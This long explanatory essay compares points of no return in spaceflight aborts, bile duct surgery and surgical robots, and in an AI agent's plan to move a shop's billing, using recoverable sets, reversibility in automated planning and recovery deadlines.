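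Aleksey Ovchinin and Nick Hague escaped a failed launch on 11 October 2018. Two minutes after liftoff, one of the rocket's four side boosters failed to separate properly and struck the central stage. Investigators traced the fault to a sensor bent during assembly. The abort system detected the failure and automatically fired the escape motors. The escape tower had separated seconds earlier, so the system used a second set of motors on the nose cover. The crew landed safely about 20 minutes after launch.

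The 1975 and 2018 failures left no time for discussion, and automatic systems handled both correctly. On STS-51-F, by contrast, the computer was acting on a false reading, and a person who understood the sensors could overrule it. Apollo's system could abort automatically during the violent early part of the ascent. It was switched off later, when failures would develop more slowly, and the decision was left to the crew.

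### Commitments after launch

A crew in Earth orbit can usually be home within hours. A crew flying to the Moon loses that option in stages, and Apollo's flight controllers polled their team before each stage. The first was translunar injection, the burn of about six minutes that sent the spacecraft towards the Moon. After that, turning back required cancelling most of the speed the burn had added, and the return could take days.

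The early Apollo flights to the Moon used a free-return path, on which the Moon's gravity bends the spacecraft's course back towards Earth, so the crew would come home even if the main engine failed on the way out. They gave up this protection at lunar orbit insertion, when they fired the engine behind the Moon to slow down and enter orbit, because they then needed an engine to leave. Apollo 8, in 1968, carried no lunar module to provide a backup engine, so its crew depended entirely on restarting the main engine.

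For most of the descent to the lunar surface, the two astronauts could abort by throttling up the descent engine, or by dropping it and lighting the ascent engine, which had no spare. If the descent engine failed close to the surface, they might hit the ground before the ascent engine could lift them. After touchdown they could leave only at certain times, because the command module passed overhead once every two hours. Controllers therefore made a series of "stay or no stay" decisions, the first within about a minute of landing.

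### Apollo 13

An oxygen tank exploded aboard Apollo 13 on 13 April 1970, almost 56 hours into the flight and some 200,000 miles from Earth. The command module was losing power and oxygen, and the spacecraft had left its free-return path about a day earlier to reach its landing site.

The Apollo 13 crew's quickest way home was to fire the main engine and turn back without going round the Moon. This would have landed them roughly a day earlier than the route they eventually took. But the engine was in the damaged part of the spacecraft, and nobody could inspect it. To make the burn powerful enough, they would also have had to discard the lunar module, which now held their working supplies of oxygen and electricity. And if the engine had stopped partway through, they could have been left on course to hit the Moon.

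Flight director Gene Kranz chose to send the Apollo 13 crew around the Moon, using the lunar module's engine. About five and a half hours after the explosion, a burn of just over half a minute put them back on a free-return path. Two hours after they passed the Moon, a second burn of about four and a half minutes shortened the journey home by about ten hours. The controllers again turned down a faster option, which would have meant dropping the damaged service module and exposing the heat shield to the cold for days. The crew splashed down 87 hours after the explosion.

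The longer route was also dangerous, because the lunar module was built to keep two men alive for about two days and now had to support three for nearly four. But the controllers could measure that danger because they knew how much water, power and oxygen remained, and the crew could reduce it by using less each hour. They could test the main engine only by firing it, and by then they would have given up the longer route. If q is the chance that the engine fails and r is the extra chance of dying on the longer journey, the direct return is better only when q is smaller than r. Nobody could estimate q reliably, but the crew could keep reducing r, which seems to be the best argument for Kranz's choice.

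### What NASA now requires

NASA has separate safety rules for vehicles that carry people. According to *NASA's Human Rating Requirements A Historical Interpretive Perspective*, many resemble the rules for any spacecraft, but some require functions that keep the crew alive when the mission fails. The 2008 edition of the main document, NPR 8705.2, called for an abort capability from the launch pad to orbit, covering at least a total loss of thrust and a loss of control. The vehicle also had to detect an impending catastrophe and begin the abort automatically. The Shuttle could not have met this standard because it could not abort while its boosters were burning.

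When NASA began paying companies to carry its astronauts, its policy required human rating only for vehicles it developed itself. NASA decided to use the same document as the basis for certifying commercial vehicles for its own missions. Spaceflight Now reported in 2010 that the requirements included an ascent abort that the computer, the crew or the ground could each command. The Soyuz pad fire is a good argument for having all three, because by then only the ground could still command an abort. NASA's current technical standard applies both to crewed systems it develops or operates and to those that fly its missions.

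### Crew Dragon and Orion

SpaceX's Crew Dragon and NASA's Orion capsules can both escape a failing rocket, but they do so differently. Crew Dragon has eight escape engines built into its sides and keeps them all the way to orbit, so one system covers the whole ascent. The planned splashdown areas move up the American coast and across the Atlantic as the rocket gains speed. In January 2020, SpaceX tested the system by triggering an escape about a minute and a half after launch, with nobody on board.

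For the crewed Artemis II Moon flight, NASA fitted the Orion capsule with a 44-foot tower designed to pull it away from the rocket in an emergency. *NASA shares Artemis II moon flyby mission overview* (Local 10, 2026) gives a launch plan in which the tower comes off after 3 minutes 18 seconds and the main stage shuts down at 8 minutes 6 seconds. An abort during roughly the last 60 per cent of the powered ascent would therefore have relied on Orion's own engines. Dropping the tower saves weight, and a capsule needs less force to get clear once it is above the thick air, but the crew depends on two systems and on a clean change from one to the other.

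NASA tested the escape tower on a small booster in 2019 (NASA, *Ascent Abort-2 Flight Test*, 2019). But the tower's abort motor was inert on Artemis I, the first flight of the full rocket. Moore's *Artemis II Overview* lists an active abort system among the "firsts" of the second flight, which was also the first to carry a crew.

Artemis II took off on 1 April 2026 with four astronauts. Its planners had spread the commitment to the Moon over more than a day. They planned for Orion and its upper stage to separate from the main stage in an orbit with a low point 17 miles above the Earth, deep in the atmosphere. Without another burn, they would come straight back down. A burn at 49 minutes would raise the low point to 115 miles, which Local 10 calls a "safe orbit". Another burn an hour later would send them out to 43,730 miles, with a low point of zero.

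A spacecraft cannot pass through a low point of zero, because the atmosphere stops it first. If nobody had fired an engine again, Orion would have returned to Earth on its own after one trip round. The time for a full orbit is

T = 2π × √(a³ / μ)

where a is half the long axis of the orbit and μ is a constant for the Earth's gravity. With a at about 41,560 kilometres, T is 23.4 hours. This is almost exactly the 23.5 hours that NASA's *Artemis II* (2025), a map of the mission, allows for checking the spacecraft. The crew could test their life support for most of a day on a path that was already taking them home. Only then did the plan call for a burn to raise the low point again, followed by translunar injection.

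That burn put Orion on a free-return path. In a briefing transcribed in Rev's *Artemis II*, a speaker explained that the gravity of the Earth and Moon would bring the crew back without major course corrections, and cited Apollo 8 and Apollo 13. Lapointe and Dvorsky report in Gizmodo that the burn succeeded at the end of the second day and that the crew splashed down off San Diego on 10 April. A free return needs very little to work, but it is slow. If life support had failed just after the burn, the crew would have taken about eight more days to get home on that path, and they would have had to rely on an engine to return sooner.

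## Points of commitment in surgery

Surgeons usually have neither an instrument that shows the limit for stopping, as a pilot's airspeed indicator does, nor a timetable that sets it, as in spaceflight. An anaesthetised patient can normally wait a few minutes, so the safety of a cut depends mainly on whether the surgeon knows what lies between the blades. In keyhole removal of the gallbladder, for example, the surgeon works through a few small holes with long instruments and a camera, and cannot feel the tissue by hand. SAGES's *Strategies for Minimizing Bile Duct Injuries*, guidance from an American surgical society, puts the number of gallbladder removals in the United States at more than 750,000 a year.

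### One duct to cut and one to leave

The liver makes bile, which drains through the common hepatic duct. The gallbladder, a pouch under the liver, stores some of this bile and connects to that duct through a side branch called the cystic duct. Below the junction, the duct is called the common bile duct and empties into the small intestine. To remove the gallbladder, the surgeon clips and cuts the cystic duct and the cystic artery, which supplies the gallbladder, since the patient needs neither afterwards.

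The common bile duct drains the whole liver. If the surgeon cuts it by mistake, bile spills into the abdomen, or backs up into the liver if clips have closed the upper end. The surgeon often removes a length of duct as well, which makes it hard to sew the two ends together. According to *Iatrogenic Bile Duct Injury in 2025*, major injuries need complex reconstruction, most often by joining a loop of small intestine to what remains of the duct near the liver. Reconstruction is a compensating action, which offsets the damage without restoring the earlier state. Bile reaches the intestine again, but many patients need repeated treatment for the rest of their lives. A practice guideline from SAGES cites one study in which long-term mortality was more than 8.8 times the expected rate.

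Cutting the correct duct is also irreversible. Once the surgeon has divided the cystic duct, they can no longer leave the gallbladder in place and try again another day. Cutting any duct is therefore a commitment point, and the surgeon needs good evidence beforehand of which duct it is.

### The critical view of safety

In 1995 the surgeon Steven Strasberg introduced a standard for that evidence, the critical view of safety. The surgeon should clip and cut only after meeting three criteria:

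- The surgeon has cleared fat and fibrous tissue from the hepatocystic triangle, the area between the cystic duct, the common hepatic duct and the lower edge of the liver.
- The lowest third of the gallbladder is free of the liver, so that the surface it was attached to is visible.
- Two structures, and only two, enter the gallbladder.

The surgeon does not have to expose the common bile duct or the common hepatic duct. SAGES recommends looking at the cleared area from both the front and the back to confirm the view.

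The standard guards against a simpler method, in which the surgeon follows the neck of the gallbladder until it narrows and assumes the narrow part is the cystic duct. If it is really the common bile duct, the surgeon may not notice the mistake while the surrounding tissue is intact. Clearing the triangle and freeing the gallbladder's base should reveal that the duct continues towards the liver. Failure to get the view is also a warning, which SAGES counts as a key benefit of the standard. A surgeon with an incomplete view should not cut, unlike pilots at V1, who continue the takeoff if neither speaks.

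### How surgeons come to cut the wrong duct

Way, Stewart and colleagues (2003), in *Causes and Prevention of Laparoscopic Bile Duct Injuries*, examined 252 major injuries using surgeons' reports, X-rays and, for 22 operations, unedited video. In 61 per cent of cases, the surgeon mistook the common bile duct for the cystic duct, cut it deliberately and removed part of it. In another 22 per cent, the surgeon damaged the side of the common hepatic duct, usually while working too close to it without seeing it. The remaining injuries were partial cuts in the common bile duct and damage to the ducts from the right side of the liver.

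The videos of the most common injury looked much alike. Tissue held the neck of the gallbladder against the common bile duct and hid the cystic duct behind it, so the common bile duct appeared to run straight into the gallbladder. In six cases, the surgeon also pulled the gallbladder upwards, which brought the two ducts into line. As the surgeon carefully cleaned the common bile duct, it began to move with the gallbladder and looked even more like the cystic duct.

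Way and colleagues attributed 97 per cent of the injuries to misperception and only 3 per cent to poor technical skill. The split depends partly on their definitions. They counted a case as misperception if the surgeon cut one duct believing it was another, or damaged an unseen duct while believing it was a safe distance away. Another analyst might have blamed some of those cases on poor judgment. The study also included only patients who had been injured, so it cannot show how often surgeons met the same misleading anatomy and read it correctly. The accident collections on rejected takeoffs have the same limitation. But the videos show skilled surgeons calmly cutting the wrong structure, which is hard to explain as clumsiness.

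Surgeons recognised 64 of the 252 injuries during the operation, and only 15 early enough to limit the damage. In 88 cases the surgeon saw an extra duct or a leak of bile, and in 33 of those explained it away, for example as an accessory duct. The upper end of the cut duct was visible in eight of the videos, and four of those surgeons missed it. Way and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to discount evidence against a judgment one has already made.

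The same bias can defeat a technical check. In a cholangiogram, the surgeon injects dye into a duct and takes an X-ray to see where it goes. The surgeons in the study took 60 routine cholangiograms. Forty-three showed the injury, but the surgeons read only nine of those correctly, and in two of the nine they had cut the duct before the film was ready. They took another 18 because they suspected an injury, and 17 of those led them to it. A surgeon who suspects an injury has probably seen something obviously wrong, so the comparison exaggerates the effect of doubt alone. Still, a routine check is much less useful if the person making it expects it to confirm what they think.

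### How often it happens

The review *When Critical View of Safety Fails* and the meta-analysis *Intraoperative Variations of Cystic Artery and Duct in Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* both give a bile duct injury rate of 0.3 to 0.7 per cent for keyhole operations, about three times the rate for open surgery. SAGES gives a rate of about 3 per 1,000, which would mean about 2,250 injuries a year in the United States. Way and colleagues thought 1 in 1,000 reasonable, while Mascagni, Rodríguez-Luna and colleagues (2021), in *Intraoperative time out to promote the implementation of the critical view*, cite a range that reaches 1.5 per cent. Researchers do not all count the same injuries, and counts that include small leaks will be higher than those limited to severed main ducts.

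Because injuries are rare, it is difficult to show that any precaution prevents them. The number of patients that a trial needs in each of two equal groups is roughly

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the injury rates without and with the precaution. The factor 7.84 gives the trial an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. For a fall from 0.3 to 0.15 per cent, n is about 15,600, so the trial needs more than 31,000 patients. SAGES doubts that anyone will ever carry out definitive studies of this kind.

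The evidence for the critical view is mostly indirect. The critical view addresses the mistake that causes most injuries, but the injury rate has not clearly fallen since surgeons adopted it as a standard. Hugh (2008), in *Psychology and Heuristics of Cholecystectomy Related Bile Duct Injury*, likewise saw little effect on published injury rates from the many prevention methods surgeons had proposed. One possible reason is that surgeons often believe they have the view when they do not.

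### When the view cannot be obtained

Inflammation or scarring can make the critical view impossible to obtain. *The difficult laparoscopic cholecystectomy* sets out a three-step plan that Strasberg proposed in 2019. The surgeon identifies the anatomy securely if conditions allow, recognises the "inflection point" when conditions become too dangerous for this, and then finishes the operation in a safer way. SAGES advises halting before the dissection reaches the dangerous area, for instance when bleeding or scar tissue stops all progress. This is the surgical equivalent of a decision deadline, because a surgeon who waits until the danger is certain may already have damaged a duct.

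The main alternatives serve the purpose of abort modes:

| Alternative | What the surgeon does | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Stop and drain | Leaves the gallbladder in place and puts a tube into it | The stones remain, and the patient may need another operation |
| Partial removal | Takes out the stones and most of the gallbladder, leaving the part nearest the ducts | The remnant may leak bile or form new stones |
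| Open surgery | Makes a larger cut to see and feel the tissue directly | Recovery is slower, and the surgeon can still misread the anatomy |
| Second surgeon | Asks a colleague to look before choosing what to do | A suitable colleague may not be available |

A surgeon can stop the operation and drain the gallbladder only while the gallbladder and its duct are intact. Partial removal remains possible for longer because it avoids the area where the surgeon cannot tell the ducts apart. A second surgeon is useful because they have not spent half an hour dissecting what they believe is the cystic duct, so they have less reason to defend that identification.

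Only weak evidence supports switching to open surgery, once the obvious way out of a difficult keyhole operation. In 33 of the cases that Way and colleagues studied, the surgeon switched because of poor exposure, but discovered the bile duct injury in only six. Some of these surgeons had probably cut the duct before they switched. Guideline Central's *Prevention of Bile Duct Injury During Cholecystectomy*, a summary of guidance from several surgical societies, makes no recommendation for or against switching because the evidence is insufficient.

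### Several commitments in one operation

Removing the head of the pancreas, usually for cancer, has several commitment points, as a flight to the Moon does. The surgeon first looks for cancer elsewhere in the abdomen, and can close the wound if it has spread. The surgeon then dissects around the large blood vessels behind the pancreas to find out whether the tumour has grown into them. If it has, the surgeon can still leave the tumour in place and build bypasses that carry bile and food around it.

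Cutting the bile duct rules out leaving the anatomy as it was, but a bypass is still possible. Cutting through the pancreas is a larger commitment, because the surgeon then generally has to complete the removal and rejoin the remaining pancreas, the bile duct and the stomach to the intestine, even if the tumour turns out to be attached to an artery. Some surgeons therefore expose the artery early in the operation, so that they learn whether the tumour is attached, the most important fact, while they can still change the plan. The surgeon has to put several cuts and discoveries in a sensible order in this operation, whereas gallbladder removal involves one main fact to establish before one main cut.

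### A pause before the clip

Guideline Central's summary suggests that surgeons pause briefly before clipping or cutting to confirm the critical view. It calls this best practice based on expert opinion, because the evidence did not support a formal recommendation. In an American College of Surgeons article, a surgeon named Brunt gives the same advice for operations in general, to pause "before you burn your bridges".

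Mascagni and colleagues tested a pause at a teaching hospital in Strasbourg. At a staff meeting in December 2018, two of them asked surgeons to stop for five seconds before clipping or cutting and point out the three criteria aloud to their assistant. Two reviewers then scored videos of 343 operations from the year before and the year after, and a third settled their disagreements.

| | Year before | Year after |
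|---|---|---|
| Operations | 171 | 172 |
| Switched to another method or stopped | 14 (8.2%) | 27 (15.7%) |
| Completed as planned, with the critical view | 25 | 64 |
| Completed as planned, without the critical view | 132 | 81 |
| Share of completed operations with the view | 15.9% | 44.1% |
| Median time to the first clip | 17 min 26 s | 23 min 12 s |

Surgeons went ahead without the view in 77 per cent of operations before the change and 47 per cent afterwards. The pause lasted five seconds, but the median time to the first clip rose by nearly six minutes, which suggests that surgeons were dissecting more thoroughly because they knew they would have to check. Senior residents, who are surgeons near the end of their training, improved most, from 7 to 39 per cent, while consultants went from 29 to 51 per cent.

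In the first year, 97 per cent of the operation reports described identifying the cystic duct and artery, but the reviewers could see two and only two structures entering the gallbladder in 54 per cent of the videos. A hospital that relied on the reports would have thought its surgeons met that criterion almost every time.

The study had no comparison hospital, and nobody checked whether surgeons actually paused. The surgeons also knew that cameras were recording them. Cameras had been running in the first year too, but the presentation may have made surgeons think someone would now be looking for the critical view. More patients in the second year had previously had an inflamed gallbladder, which could explain some of the extra time and the changes of method. Past inflammation would probably have made the view harder to obtain, though, so it cannot easily explain the improvement. The share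 of operations with the view also fell from almost 70 per cent soon after the meeting and settled at about 45 per cent.

There were no major bile duct injuries in either year, but at a rate of 0.3 per cent only about one would be expected in 343 operations, so the study cannot show whether the pause prevents them. Six patients had complications, mostly bile leaks. None of the six had an operation completed with the critical view, but only 89 operations met that standard. Even at the 1.4 per cent complication rate of operations completed without the view, those 89 would most likely have produced one complication or none.

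### Slowing down and checklists

Experienced surgeons vary their level of attention during an operation. Carol-anne Moulton and colleagues, in *Slowing Down to Stay Out of Trouble in the Operating Room* (2010), interviewed and observed surgeons in Toronto to find out when they move from routine work to more deliberate effort. The surgeons planned some of these shifts because they knew a step would be difficult, and made others in response to something unexpected. A surgeon who has mistaken the common bile duct for the cystic duct may notice nothing unexpected, and Way and colleagues found nothing unusual recorded in 57 of the reports they read. A planned pause is the better defence against that mistake because it does not depend on the surgeon first becoming suspicious.

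The World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist requires the whole operating team to pause before anaesthesia, before the first incision, and before the patient leaves the operating room. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes et al., 2009) reported that after eight hospitals around the world adopted the checklist, deaths fell from 1.5 to 0.8 per cent and complications from 11 to 7 per cent. But *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach et al., 2014), which covered more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals, found only a small fall in deaths, from 0.71 to 0.65 per cent, which could have been due to chance.

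Neither study had a randomised comparison. The eight hospitals had volunteered for a closely supervised project, whereas many in Ontario adopted the checklist because the province required them to report its use. Those reports do not show how carefully teams used it. The checklist probably helps most where it gets teams to take basic precautions they had been missing. It does not include a pause just before a surgeon cuts a duct, so these results provide little evidence about the five-second rule.

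### Judging the view from video

Software that analyzes video of the operation could check the criteria without being influenced by the surgeon's expectations. Researchers train such systems on videos that surgeons have scored. *Cholec80-CVS* is one public dataset for this purpose, built on videos of 80 gallbladder operations from Strasbourg that vary in patient, surgeon and lighting.

The scores are uncertain because raters disagree. In *Surgical quality assessment of critical view of safety*, 19 surgeons and 31 surgical residents scored 283 videos. Their overall agreement was 0.63, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Agreement was highest on whether two structures entered the gallbladder (0.72) and lowest on whether the surgeon had cleared the triangle (0.50). Pilots can read their airspeed from an instrument, but surgeons have to judge whether the triangle is clear enough, and they can disagree.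 A model trained on their scores will inherit some of that disagreement.

DeepCVS, which researchers in Strasbourg described in 2022, assesses the three criteria from still images of 201 operations. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on images that meet a criterion and images that do not, was about 71 per cent. Guessing would score 50. GoNoGoNet, from Madani and colleagues (2022), colours the picture to show where dissection should be safe and where it would be dangerous. Its developers built it from videos of 290 operations in many hospitals.

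Both tests compared a computer's output with surgeons' labels on recorded video. Agreement with the labels does not show that surgeons who use the system will injure fewer ducts, and a trial to test this would face the same sample-size problem as a trial of the pause. False reassurance is a particular danger, because a surgeon who has already mistaken the common bile duct for the cystic duct would have one more reason to cut if the system rated the view as adequate. The systems therefore seem more useful for prompting a surgeon to look again than for confirming that it is safe to cut.

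### Robots that clip and cut

Some research robots now carry out the irreversible steps themselves. In *SRT-H* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a robot successfully clipped and cut the ducts and arteries of all eight gallbladders it was tested on, without human intervention. The gallbladders came from dead pigs and had not been used in the robot's training.

SRT-H has two layers. A high-level model processes the camera images and issues instructions in ordinary language, and a low-level model turns each instruction into movements. The team trained the system on about 18,000 demonstrations on more than 30 gallbladders, according to its project page, *SRT-H* (2025). In some demonstrations, the operator deliberately put the instruments in a bad position and then showed how to recover. The high-level model can issue a correction, such as moving the left gripper closer, instead of the next task.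 In one recording, the clip applier was about to close around both tubes, and a correction redirected it to one. ZME Science reports that the robot went through 17 steps in each operation and corrected itself about six times on average.

This kind of recovery works for a missed grasp or a badly aimed clip, because the robot can try again, but not for a cut through the wrong duct. The project page describes recovering from "small, non-critical mistakes". Because a cut can't be undone by trying again, the robot has to finish its corrections before the scissors close. The experiment did not test whether it would recognise misleading anatomy of the kind Way and colleagues described. The team concentrated on clipping and cutting and left out the dissection that produces the critical view.

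Eight successes are compatible, at the usual 95 per cent level, with a true success rate as low as 63 per cent. To show that a robot injures the bile duct in fewer than 3 operations per 1,000, a team would need about 1,000 consecutive operations without an injury. The tests also involved no breathing, real bleeding or fogged lenses, though the robot coped when the researchers added red dye to imitate blood. Its wrist cameras were too bulky for keyhole surgery, and a person had to reload the clips and change the instruments.

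Two experiments in 2026 moved to live animals. *In vivo feasibility study of humanoid robots in surgery* (2026) describes gallbladder removals on two live pigs in which humanoid robots took part. Cockerill (2026), in *World First*, reports that surgeons controlled the robots throughout. The team confirmed the critical view but had no clip applier that fitted the robots, so people clipped the duct and artery with ordinary keyhole instruments. So neither this study nor SRT-H tested an autonomous cut through the cystic duct of a living animal.

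*From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (2026) describes a system that cut living tissue by itself. It removed the appendix in three of four live rabbits, using electrosurgery, which cuts tissue by passing a high-frequency current through it. A surgeon placed the instruments, checked that their starting position resembled those in the training demonstrations, told the system which phase of the operation it was in, and could take back control at any time. In the fourth rabbit, one arm started in an awkward position, and a safety limit on the joints stopped the attempt before the system could act. The appendix was not removed, but an abort before the first movement does about as little harm as an abort can.

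Robots in hospitals have much less independence. *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics* cites a survey of 49 surgical robots that US regulators cleared between 2015 and 2023. On a scale from 0 to 5, where 5 is full autonomy, 86 per cent were at level 1, meaning they assist a surgeon who remains in control. Three reached level 3, and the review found none at level 4 or 5 in clinical use. One cleared robot removes prostate tissue autonomously, but it follows a plan the surgeon has drawn up.

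A robot being developed for partial kidney removal has a similar check. *Occupancy Network-Guided Autonomous Robotic Partial Nephrectomy* (2026) criticises SRT-H and related systems for relying on detecting and correcting errors, with no guarantee that the next state will be safe. Its robot divides the operation into defined stages and produces a complete cutting plan before it cuts. A human supervisor oversees the change from planning to cutting and can order a new plan. The supervisor can catch a bad cut only if it shows up in the plan, so the check depends on how accurately the robot has mapped the kidney and the tumour.

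## Finding the points of no return in a plan

An AI agent that works in software can often write out its whole plan before it begins, so people can check the plan for points of no return. Suppose a shop asks an agent to move its billing to a new provider. The agent proposes six steps: export the customer records, create accounts with the new provider, switch billing over, email 12,000 customers, charge their cards, and delete the old database. The hosting company can restore the database for 30 days after it is deleted.

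The shop can't unsend the emails, but it can reverse the deletion for a month, even though deletion looks like the dangerous step. The point of no return depends on which earlier state the shop would want to get back to.

### The recoverable set

For a chosen safe destination, the recoverable set contains every state from which available actions can reach that destination within given limits of time, cost and authority. If D is the set of states that count as safe, then

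R = { s : some sequence of permitted actions leads from s into D within time T and at a cost of at most C }

A step is a point of no return for D if the state before it is in R and the state after it is not. The state includes the date, so waiting counts as a step too. An option that expires on day 30 is available on day 29 and gone by day 31, even if the agent does nothing in between.

If the shop wants everything exactly as it was, it leaves the recoverable set when the emails go out. If it would accept correct billing by the old provider, with refunds and apologies where needed, it stays in the set as long as it can restore the database. If it only wants correct billing by either provider, it stays in the set as long as a correct copy of the records exists somewhere.

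Which steps are points of no return also depends on who is acting. If the average charge is $40, refunding all 12,000 customers costs $480,000. An agent that may refund up to $1,000 can repay only 25 of them. Charging the 26th card is therefore a point of no return for an agent acting alone, but not for the shop, because its finance manager can approve the remaining refunds. Getting approval takes time, though, as it did in the Soyuz pad fire.

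The table gives a way back from each step. The 30 days are part of the task, and the other limits are assumptions.

| Step | Inverse or compensating action | Safe destination | Time window | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export records | Delete the copy | Old provider, nothing changed | Until the copy leaves the shop's own systems | Agent |
| Create accounts | Close them and have the new provider delete the data | Old provider, nothing changed for customers | Until the first charge | Agent |
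| Switch billing | Switch back | Old provider | 90 days, when the old provider closes the shop's account | Shop manager |
| Email 12,000 customers | Send a correction | Either provider, with customers correctly informed | Until customers act on the first email | Shop manager |
| Charge cards | Cancel or refund the payments | Either provider, with customers repaid | Cancel until the provider collects the money; refund for 180 days | Agent up to $1,000 in total, then finance manager |
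| Delete old database | Restore it | Old provider, with records as they stood at deletion | 30 days | Database administrator |

### Working backwards from safety

A program can compute the recoverable set by starting at the destination. It puts the safe states in the set, then looks for states outside it from which one permitted action leads in. It adds each such state if the total time and cost are still within the limits, and repeats this until there is nothing more to add. If V(s) is the shortest time needed to reach safety from state s, then V is zero in the safe states, and elsewhere

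V(s) = the smallest value, over all permitted actions a, of [time for a + V(state after a)]

The destination here is the old provider, with complete records and customers repaid. Suppose switching back takes 1 hour, sending a correction 1 hour, making the refunds 3 hours and restoring the database 19 hours, and the shop does these steps one after another.

| Last step the agent completed | What the shop must do | Time to safety |
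|---|---|---|
| Create accounts | Nothing, because the old provider is still billing | 0 hours |
| Switch billing | Switch back | 1 hour |
| Email customers | Send a correction as well | 2 hours |
| Charge cards | Refund the charges as well | 5 hours |
| Delete database | Restore the database as well | 24 hours |

If the shop must be able to bill through the old provider again within eight hours, the point of no return comes as soon as the agent carries out the deletion. If the shop can wait two days, the point comes only when the recovery window is about to close.

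The computation is small, since six steps, each either done or not, and 40 possible dates give at most 2,560 states. The hard part is listing the facts and actions correctly. Leaving out a way back makes the set of states with a way back too small, as it did for the New Zealand Hercules crew who did not have the details of the Italian airstrip. It is worse to leave out an obstacle, because the set is then too large and the plan appears to have a way back that does not exist.

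Control engineers call this kind of calculation reachability analysis and use it for machines whose state changes continuously. For an aircraft on its takeoff roll, the state is its speed and the length of runway ahead, and the recoverable set for stopping contains every combination from which the brakes can still stop it on the runway. Engineers can also allow for disturbances such as wind by counting a state as recoverable only if the controls can cope with the worst disturbance assumed. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) compares this analysis with its own software guard for AI agents, which searches backwards for actions that would undo a proposed one. The guard uses a hand-written list of which tools undo which, so it depends on that list being right.

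### Day 28 and day 35

If the deletion happens on day 0, the hosting company will restore the database until day 30. If the shop takes one day to notice a fault and decide what to do, and another day to restore everything, it can recover only from faults that arise by day 28, which is the decision deadline.

This assumes that people notice faults quickly. A customer the new provider charges twice will probably complain within a day or so, but one it fails to charge may never complain. The shop would find the missing charge only by reconciliation, which means comparing the payments it received with the payments it was owed. If the new provider's first monthly statement arrives on day 35, the shop learns of the missing charges five days after the old database is permanently gone.

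So the plan's 30-day recovery period is useless against the faults only reconciliation can reveal. Someone reading the steps could easily miss this, because each step looks reasonable on its own. The agent exported the records before deleting them, the deletion is recoverable, and there is a check. The problem appears only when the reader compares the date of the check with the decision deadline.

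The recovery path also gets longer as time passes. A database restored on day 20 contains the records as they stood on day 0. Only the new provider has the new customers, changed addresses and cancelled subscriptions since then, so the shop has to copy them back before the old provider can bill correctly. The shop can recover only while every part of the path is available. If the old provider closed the shop's account on day 14 instead of day 90, the decision deadline would be day 12, no matter how long the hosting company kept the database.

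### Reversibility in automated planning

Automated planning is a branch of AI in which a program searches for a sequence of actions that leads from a starting state to a goal. Researchers in this field have a stricter idea than recoverability. In the definition that Morak, Chrpa and colleagues, in *On Action Reversibility in Lifted Planning*, restate, an action a is reversible in a set of states if, for every state s in the set where a is possible, some sequence of actions π brings back exactly that state:

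π(a(s)) = s

The action is uniformly reversible if the same sequence works in all of those states. For example, unloading a package reverses loading it, whatever the package or truck.

This work shows that a fixed sequence can reverse an action from every possible state only if the action's preconditions mention everything that the action and the sequence touch. For example, if the agent runs a command that sets a customer's billing date to the 1st, customers who used to pay on the 10th and the 20th will look the same afterwards, and no fixed sequence can restore both dates. The agent can still reverse the change if it saves the old dates first. The export in the billing plan does this, provided that it includes every field the later steps will overwrite.

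Morak and colleagues also prove that reversibility is undecidable in its most general form, so no program can determine it correctly in every case. It becomes decidable when the list of objects is fixed, although the worst cases need enormous amounts of memory. The shop's customers and tools are a known list, and its plan has six steps, so these limits are unlikely to matter much here.

An earlier project tried to give people who manage rented cloud computers an undo command. *Supporting Undoability in Systems Operations* (Weber, Wada and colleagues, 2013) describes an approach based on an abstract model of what each operation does. The resulting tool, which the Australian research organisation Data61 (2014) offered as a free download, let people mark a checkpoint, make changes, and then either commit to them or roll them back. It included a checker that analysed which changes could be undone.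 Running the opposite command was often not enough to undo a change. The same team's slides, *Automatic Undo for Cloud Management via AI Planning* (2012), point out that attaching a disk to a running machine is easy, but detaching it may not be. A rule that adds machines automatically can change how many are running, so deleting the rule does not necessarily restore the earlier state.

An action can be recoverable without being reversible, and vice versa. The emails can't be unsent, but the shop can still reach a safe state after sending them. Refunding a double charge restores the customer's balance, so the charge would count as reversible in a model that tracks only balances. But if the customer's rent payment bounced in the meantime, the refund does not repair that. The recoverable set is more useful to a shop deciding whether to let an agent proceed, because defining it requires someone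 to state which end states are acceptable.

### When the way back may fail

Restoring a database or refunding a card does not always work. In *Weak and Strong Reversibility of Non-deterministic Actions*, Med, Chrpa and colleagues distinguish two kinds of reversibility for actions with uncertain outcomes. An action is weakly reversible if there is some chance of undoing it whatever effect it had, and strongly reversible if undoing it is certain to succeed eventually.

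Their example is airing a room by opening the door and the window. Closing the window may break it, and nothing in the example repairs a broken window, so airing the room is only weakly reversible. If the window can break only in a draught, closing the door before the window makes airing the room strongly reversible. The billing plan has a similar risk. If the shop refunds customers before it stops the new provider's scheduled charges, the provider may charge them again.

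A strong way back has no time limit, however. Tossing a coin until it lands heads will succeed eventually, but with three tosses the chance is 87.5 per cent. When there is a deadline, the program has to compute a probability instead. Let P(s, k) be the best chance of reaching safety from state s with k days left. Then

P(s, k) = the largest value, over all permitted actions a, of the average of P(next state, k − days taken by a)

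where each possible next state counts in proportion to its probability. The shop then chooses a threshold, such as 99 per cent, and treats a state as recoverable only if P reaches it.

Suppose that each attempt to restore the database takes a day and works nine times in ten, and that failures are independent. Noticing and deciding still take a day in total.

| Chance of recovery the shop requires | Attempts to allow for | Decision deadline |
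|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | Day 28 |
| 99% | 2 | Day 27 |
| 99.9% | 3 | Day 26 |

The calculation depends on the attempts being independent. If the backup itself is corrupt, every attempt fails and the extra days don't help. The shop would learn more from a trial restoration than from a longer calculation.

Without good probabilities, a planner can instead choose how many failures a plan must tolerate. *Fault Tolerant Planning* describes plans that still work if up to n unlikely failures occur. This is stricter than requiring some chance of success and looser than requiring a guarantee. A recovery that tolerates one failed restoration has to begin early enough for two attempts, which again puts the deadline at day 27.

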